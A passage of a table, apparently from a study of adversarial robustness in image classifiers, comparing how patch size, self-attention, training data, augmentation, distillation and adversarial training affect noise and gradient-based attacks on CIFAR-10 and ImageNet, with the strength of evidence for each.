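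| Larger patches | Fine random noise may average out, while regular stripes may survive | Perturbations move to lower frequencies; PGD success stays near 100% | Strong for the spectrum on CIFAR-10; the noise prediction is reasoning only |
| Self-attention | High-frequency random noise succeeds less often, low-frequency noise more often | Phase attacks gain on pixel attacks; basic transfer from convolutional networks may weaken | Moderate for noise, with one training recipe; weaker for attacks on ready-made models |
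| Training dataset | Coarse patterns should matter more on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10 | Perturbations are higher-frequency on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet | Strong for gradient perturbations; indirect for noise |
| Strong augmentation | Random noise succeeds less often | Effect unclear | Strong for Gaussian noise, with the architecture held fixed |
| Distillation from a convolutional network | Weaknesses may resemble the teacher's | Pixel attacks gain on phase attacks | Moderate for gradient attacks, from one pair of models; none for noise |
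| Adversarial training | Success falls, with coarse patterns keeping more of their effect | Success falls sharply; low frequencies become relatively more useful on CIFAR-10 | Strong on CIFAR-10; little shift in frequency on ImageNet |
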